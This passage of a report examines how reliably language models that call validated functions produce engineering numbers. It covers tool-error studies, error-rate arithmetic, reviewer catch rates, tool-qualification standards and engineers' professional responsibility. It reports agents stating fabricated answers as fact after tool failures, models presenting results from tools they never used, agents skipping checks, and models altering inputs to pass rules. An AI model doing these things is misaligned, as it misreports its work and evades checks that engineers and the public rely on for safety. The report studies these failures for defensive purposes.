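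Six models accepted 40.2 percent of the altered numbers when these came from code the models had run, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could use tools. When two Qwen models repeated an altered number, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict at least 88 percent of the time.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared wrong values with explicit errors in longer tasks, such as booking travel. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. Numbers in these results were off by 20 to 60 percent. The models also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs without an added fault. If they did so at the same rate in the other runs, the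 wrong value itself explains the reaction in only about 44 percent of them:

(0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268) = 0.44

Incomplete results are another risk. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 percent of the runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at up to 38 percent, when the tool returned only part of the data. Agents more often reported failure when a tool denied access. A road analysis that returned four segments out of five would be a similar case of partial data.

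The evidence on simply instructing models to check tool results is mixed. Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, which lowered the share of altered numbers they accepted from 40.2 to 30.4 percent without reducing accuracy when the tool worked. In Kraishan's test, an instruction to check each result made no difference. A separate monitoring program did better in the test by Kaynar and colleagues. It compared the agent's work with the tools' output and flagged what the agent should correct, which lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

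A model that reports tool errors too readily would also be a problem, because a validated function is usually right. Suppose a function returns a wrong value once in 1,000 calls. At the rates Kraishan measured, a model making 10,000 calls would react to about 6 of the 10 wrong values, but also report problems with about 2,700 correct ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since some of the reports in fault-free runs concerned genuine problems such as failed logins. It is still better to test the function thoroughly beforehand and compare its results with known limits than to rely on the model to notice errors.

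### Reporting the result

A model can receive the right number and still report a different one. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, studied this with PHREEQC, an established program that simulates water chemistry. Models wrote the inputs for a simulation, ran it and used the results to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The program's main report gave each value to the same number of digits as the answer options. A model could also have the program write chosen values to a separate file with more digits.

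In one case, the main report gave a pH of 2.751 and the separate file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the separate file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. Models missed the main report much more often when the software saved it as a file instead of putting it in the prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 then left it unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs. In a test that reused simulations GPT-5.2 had already run and changed only how it received the report, saving the report as a file lowered the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points.

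The test exaggerates the practical harm, because the answer options often differ only in the last digit, and a pH of 2.750 instead of 2.751 would rarely matter. A more serious error occurred when the separate file contained a different quantity and the model used that in its answer. For instance, the pipe's friction loss is 0.294 m of water, or 2.9 kilopascals. A model that reported 2.9 m would overstate the loss tenfold.

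Telling the models to round correctly did not help. They did better when told to answer from the main report, and once they had seen the correct value they gave it about 99 percent of the time. A function that returns one clearly labelled value makes this mistake even less likely.

Some models also present results from tools they never used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found this to be common in some of the 13 models it tested and attributed it largely to the software that connected the models to the tools. Developers can therefore prevent much of it without changing the model.

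Software can check for both problems by comparing each number in an answer with the values that the functions returned. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues did something similar after their experiment by rerunning all 11,007 simulations and automatically tracing which values each model had computed, received and reported. Such a check would catch the wrongly shortened pH or an invented result, but not the head loss of 0.44 m for the narrower pipe, because the function did return that number.

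## What the measured error rates mean for high-stakes engineering

Function calls lower the error rate, but an engineer designing a bridge or a fire pump also needs to know how often a wrong number will reach the finished design and make it unsafe. Estimating that requires knowing the size and direction of the errors, how much testing supports the measured rate, and how many errors people catch.

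### Average error and safety

Suppose two systems each calculate the load on 100 steel rods, and the true load on every rod is 100 kN. System A is off by 5 kN each time. System B is exactly right for 90 rods and 50 kN too low for the other 10. Both have a mean absolute error of 5 kN.

An engineer then makes each rod 1.5 times as strong as the calculated load requires. With system A, the weakest rods can carry at least 1.5 × 95 = 142.5 kN. With system B, ten rods can carry only 1.5 × 50 = 75 kN, so they will break. A rod is too weak if

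1.5 × calculated load < true load

which happens when the calculated load is more than 33 percent too low. Smaller underestimates also matter, because the same margin has to cover weak steel, poor workmanship and unexpected loads. An overestimate of 50 kN would only waste steel.

Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is more dangerous depends on how the engineer uses the number. If the calculated head loss in a pipe is too low, the engineer may choose too weak a pump. If it is too high, the calculated pressure at the far end of the pipe will be too low, and a valve chosen for that pressure may burst. For a material's strength, the dangerous error is an overestimate.

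Small input errors can also cause larger errors in the result. The overturning moment from dry soil behind a retaining wall is proportional to the cube of the wall's height. If a model reads 1.2 m as 1.0 m, the height is 17 percent too low, but the calculated moment is 42 percent too low. A safety factor of 1.5 is not enough to cover that error.

In the heat-shield test, Zheng and colleagues reported the size of errors but not their direction. GPT-5.2's answers were off by 10 to 50 percent on 9.8 percent of the problems, and missing or off by at least 50 percent on another 9.3 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, these shares were 14.5 and 19.3 percent.

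Counting missing answers together with very wrong ones hides a difference that matters for safety, because nobody can build from a missing answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that a plausible but unjustified answer is more dangerous than a refusal. GPT-5.2 answered 95 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5 answered all of them. The share of answers that were present but wrong by at least half was therefore probably about 4 percent for GPT-5.2 and 19 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, a much wider gap than in the published figures.

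How easily people can spot an error also matters. Confusing two friction factors gave a head loss of 0.074 m for the pipe, which is 75 percent too low but looks normal. A result of 294 m would be a far larger error, but most engineers would reject it on sight.

### What clean test runs prove

If a system's true error rate is p, the probability that n independent trials show no error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate after a clean record:

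p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The highway experiment tested four models on one road, so even four perfect analyses would have shown little about how the models perform on other roads. A single error in 300 trials also raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

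The same arithmetic limits what testing can prove about the software in safety systems. In *IEC 61508*, a talk on the safety standard of that name, EL-Sayed (2024) considers a target of one failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one machine, and 99 percent confidence takes 4.6 million hours. EL-Sayed describes software assessment as qualitative, and safety standards also accept evidence about how a tool's makers developed and tested it.

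The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 86.7 percent of attempts at the complete structural requests set by Qin and colleagues. If its failures were random, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on 65 percent of the tasks (0.867³ = 0.65). It did so on 78 percent, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. Running ten tasks 30 times each is therefore much weaker evidence than running 300 different tasks. A model that is asked the same question again will often repeat its mistake.

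### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system has an error rate of 4.8 percent, as the best medical agents with purpose-built calculators did, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the wrong answers. The share that gets through is

0.048 × 0.10 = 0.0048, or 1 answer in 208

A project with 500 such calculations would contain 2.4 unnoticed errors on average and have a 91 percent chance of containing at least one. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the reviewer cannot know which ones.

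The 90 percent catch rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would let through 1 wrong answer in every 42 answers, and one who caught 99 percent would let through 1 in 2,083. The rate probably varies with the kind of error. When Gull and colleagues altered a rule in correct engineering solutions, language models acting as judges caught at most 37 percent of the changes. At 37 percent, 1 wrong answer in every 33 answers would get through, though a human engineer might do much better or worse. The human rate can't be calculated from reports of past incidents, because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

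Review achieves less when the reviewer and the model rely on the same mistaken source. Suppose a quarter of the errors come from such a source and the reviewer catches none of them:

0.048 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.0156, or 1 answer in 64

Even if the reviewer caught every other error, 1 answer in 83 would still be wrong.

In September 2026, CROSS, a British system through which professionals confidentially report structural and fire safety problems, published *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance*. The report concerns a worked example in published guidance that may wrongly apply an allowance for extra strength in concrete near a support. If it does, an engineer who followed the example and a checker who compared the design with it would both accept the same error. A function would also reproduce the error if its developers had used the example as a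 test case.

The UK's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) addresses shared mistakes in its *Calculation models* guidance on language models. For the more demanding checks in the UK's design manual for roads and bridges, which require independent tools as well as independent people, the designer must record which language model they used, and the checker should not use the same model or any product built on it. Many companies' own tools are commercial models under another name, so a firm has to find out what its tools run on. Functions carry the same risk, because a checker who calls the designer's function will reproduce any bug in it.

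### Mistakes that conventional software did not prevent

The following incidents involved conventional software, but the mistakes resemble those that remain when a language model calls a validated function.

*What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house in which the walls on one floor did not line up with those below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry walls as slim concrete ones. The software treated them as stiff beams that helped to support the load, and so underestimated the reinforcement the slab needed. The slab was built with less than half the necessary reinforcement, and it cracked. Nobody had checked the model, done a basic hand calculation or arranged an independent review. The software may have correctly analysed the structure it was given, as OpenSeesPy did for the beam with an added support.

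Other mistakes were in the software. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a program whose database had wrong data for a steel section. Any design that used that section would have contained the error. In a 2016 case from the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports*, a building control officer noticed the same calculation error in repeated submissions. A flaw in the design software had caused the error, and the designers had missed it.

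Lengthy output can also make a design look more reliable than it is. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes a case in which someone without an engineering qualification used a computer program to design retaining walls 1.2 m high and produced more than 40 pages of calculations. A chartered engineer found that the bending moment was wrong and that the walls could overturn. A language model can write 40 pages in minutes, so the length of a calculation is now even weaker evidence that its author understood it.

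### How safety standards treat software tools

Engineers have rules for deciding when they can rely on a software tool. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 covers cars, and DO-178C covers aircraft software, with a supplement on tools called DO-330. All three concern tools for developing safety-related software, so they do not apply to an ordinary pump calculation. They would apply if the head loss were used to set a value in a controller, such as the pressure at which it shuts down a pump.

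EL-Sayed explains that IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the safety software. A T2 tool tests the software and could miss a fault. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the software or its data and could introduce a fault. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool matches its specification, and they must qualify each new version.

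Part 8 of ISO 26262 takes account of whether anyone would notice a tool's mistake. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* sets out the two ratings that an engineer has to make:

- Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not affect safety, and TI2 otherwise.
- Tool error detection is TD1 if the engineer has high confidence that something will prevent or detect the wrong output, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

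According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, a tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if its detection rating is TD2 and TCL3 if it is TD3, and both levels require qualification. Developers can qualify a tool by testing it, by examining how its makers developed it, or by pointing to a long record of successful use.

Developers of aircraft software must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without verifying it, according to Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. If the output becomes part of the aircraft's software, the required tool qualification level (TQL) ranges from TQL-1, for the most critical software, to TQL-4. A tool that can only miss errors needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that searches software for faults, the tool qualification standard DO-330 requires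 developers to write down what the tool should do, plan how to verify it, track and resolve faults, and make sure everyone uses the qualified version.

Applied to the pump controller, the three standards would probably require the following:

| | Validated function | Model that fills in the inputs | Answer written from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8 | Qualification, unless other checks would reliably catch a wrong result | Qualification, unless someone reliably checks every input | Qualification, unless someone reliably checks the whole calculation |
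| DO-330 | Requirements, tests, fault tracking and version control | The same evidence for the model, or verification of every input | The same evidence for the search and the model, or verification of the result |
| IEC 61508 | Evidence that this version matches its specification | Evidence that the model extracts inputs as specified, renewed for each version | Evidence for every step from the search to the written answer |

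A developer can realistically meet these requirements for a function. The Colebrook equation is a precise specification, and the function returns the same result every time for the same inputs. A specification for the model might require it to extract the diameter correctly from any description an engineer could write, but tests can cover only a small sample of those descriptions.

The company that runs the model may also replace it every few months. *ESBMC* warns that a tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes its capabilities. For tools qualified under the older aircraft rules, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an impact analysis whenever the tool or its operating environment changes.

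Checking the model's output is therefore easier than qualifying the model. To check a function call for the pipe's friction factor, an engineer would compare three inputs with the original question. To check an answer written from documents, the engineer would have to confirm the equation and repeat the calculation, so the model would have saved little work beyond the search.

EL-Sayed describes a planned third edition of IEC 61508 that makes this trade-off explicit by grading the confidence a tool needs from 1 to 4. A tool that could introduce errors into the most critical functions would need only level 1 if its users detected errors directly in its input or output, but level 4 if they had no means of doing so.

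These checks help only if they run. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for car software and argues that a check is unreliable if the AI agent can skip it. The assistant therefore offers verification as a separate tool that the developer can start at any time, but the developer can skip it too. For a numerical function, it is safer to run the rule checks automatically on every call, as CrossTraffic's standard highway functions do with only a short list of rules.

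*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes classifying every AI tool under ISO 26262 and checking its output with conventional software, which would leave little work for people. It does not report experience with this approach. Standards for AI tools are still in development. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard on AI planned for the end of 2026.

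### Who is responsible for the answer

Professional bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot be accountable or replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. The Institution of Structural Engineers places responsibility on the person who used the language model.

How closely the engineer must be involved is a harder question. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), considers a hypothetical engineer who used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer sealed the plans after only a cursory review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

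The society's ethics board judged the engineer's conduct unethical for failing to maintain "responsible charge", though it did not object to the tool itself. Under the society's definition, the engineer must take part from the beginning and make or supervise the decisions, so reviewing a document after someone else has prepared it is not enough. For a calculation, that would mean choosing the procedure and its limits before the model runs, as well as checking the result.

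The opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. The board finds in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but finds in its conclusion that engineers have no ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. It still encourages engineers to consider telling the client.

State licensing rules can impose similar requirements. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) summarises North Carolina's rule, under which engineers must have direct control over the work they certify, know it fully and be able to answer questions about it. The rule covers all professional work, so it would cover a calculation made with a model's help. An engineer who could not explain why the Colebrook equation applied to the pipe would probably not satisfy it.

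Developers may also bear some responsibility. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. These people could include those who write the functions and rule checks.

IStructE's guidance is stricter. It advises engineers to ask a language model for the formula and its source but to do the calculation themselves. It also strongly discourages using a model as an independent checker, because models lack the experience and judgment to recognise subtle but serious errors. Its evidence on arithmetic is weak and out of date, because it is largely GPT-4's own description of its reliability from June 2025. The advice against relying on a model as the only checker has better support, because models still often accept plausible wrong numbers from tools.

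What a human check can catch depends on how detailed it is. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* describes levels ranging from a review of the overall process to a detailed check of every element. A process review could confirm that Colebrook is the right equation but miss a roughness in the wrong unit.

### Should models be limited to approved functions?

Some firms may decide that a model can give a number only if it comes from an approved function. The best argument for this rule is that it makes review manageable. The reviewer has to check the choice of function, its inputs and the reported result, but not every line of a new calculation, and the firm has to test each function only once. IStructE's *Calculation models* guidance on scripts recommends the same approach for engineers' own programs, building them from already verified equations so that checkers can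 concentrate on the overall process.

The main practical objection is limited coverage. In the medical test that compared formulas, code and functions, the researchers had functions for only 22 of the 55 calculators. An engineer whose case falls outside the approved set still has to do the calculation, and may do it by hand, use an untested spreadsheet, or describe the case as one the software covers. The designer of the cracked slab made that last mistake by entering masonry walls as concrete ones. A firm that restricts its models therefore needs a clear procedure for cases that no function fits.

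False confidence is another risk. Suppose a model working from documents is wrong 10 percent of the time and a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, so 1.0 percent of the answers are wrong and unnoticed. Functions reduce the error rate to 4.8 percent, but the reviewer now trusts the "approved" label and catches only 75 percent:

0.048 × 0.25 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent

The more accurate system would then let more errors through. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a firm should measure how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how often the model is wrong.

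The restriction also leaves some of strong models' abilities unused. GPT-6 Astra exposed mistakes in the reference solutions of *TheoPhysEval*, and a model that can run its own code could find errors in approved functions in the same way. For instance, a short independent calculation would have revealed the bug in the steroid conversion.

A firm can get some of both benefits by taking the final number from the approved function and having a different model recalculate it with its own code. Separate software then compares the two results and stops if they disagree. If the function route is wrong 4.8 percent of the time and the second model 10 percent, independently of each other, the share of answers that need an engineer's attention is at most about

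1 − 0.952 × 0.90 = 0.143, or 1 answer in 7

In about two-thirds of these cases, the function's answer would be right and the second model's answer would be wrong. The comparison would catch most bugs and wrong units, but not a misreading that both models share, such as taking "smooth" to mean zero roughness.

ISO 26262 and DO-178C allow developers to use an unqualified tool if they reliably check its output, so the standards do not require a complete ban on calculations outside the approved functions. When an approved function covers a routine calculation, there is little reason to accept a number from anywhere else. For an unusual calculation, the better choice depends on whether an engineer would leave fewer mistakes working alone or checking a strong model's work. The error rates used here come from tests of models without an engineer, so they do not show which approach leaves fewer mistakes.

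### What a record of an answer must contain

A reviewer can check an answer only if the system keeps enough information to reconstruct it. IStructE's guidance on scripts recommends returning each result together with its unit, the design standard and equation number, the software version, the assumptions and the limits. It also recommends logging the values that go into and come out of each step. A model-assisted calculation needs a few more items, including the user's original words and the model's version. For the pipe, a usable record could look like this:

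| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | The user's full text, including the word "smooth" |
| Purpose | Choosing a pump, so a low result is the dangerous error |
| Inputs | Diameter 0.15 m, roughness 0.000045 m, Reynolds number 100,000 and length 100 m, each with its source |
| Assumptions | Water at 20 °C, with a viscosity of 0.000001 m²/s |
| Procedure | Colebrook equation with the Darcy friction factor, with the standard, edition and equation number |
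| Limits | Full round pipe and turbulent flow |
| Software | Name and version of each function, with its test results |
| Language model | Name and version, with every function call it made |
| Checks | Each rule and its outcome, including rejected calls and what the model changed afterwards |
| Result | Friction factor 0.01947, head loss 0.294 m of water |
| Review | Who checked the answer, what they checked, and which independent method they used |

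The rejected calls matter because a model may have changed an input only to satisfy a rule. The source of each input shows whether a value such as roughness came from the user, a table or the model's guess.

The entries also have to stay linked, as the records are in the system built by Qin and colleagues. If the required software is unavailable, that system records this instead of substituting an unverified result. The record should keep the model's actual requests as well as the prompt, since the same prompt may produce different requests on a second run. A reviewer who has the inputs and the function's version can repeat the calculation without the language model.
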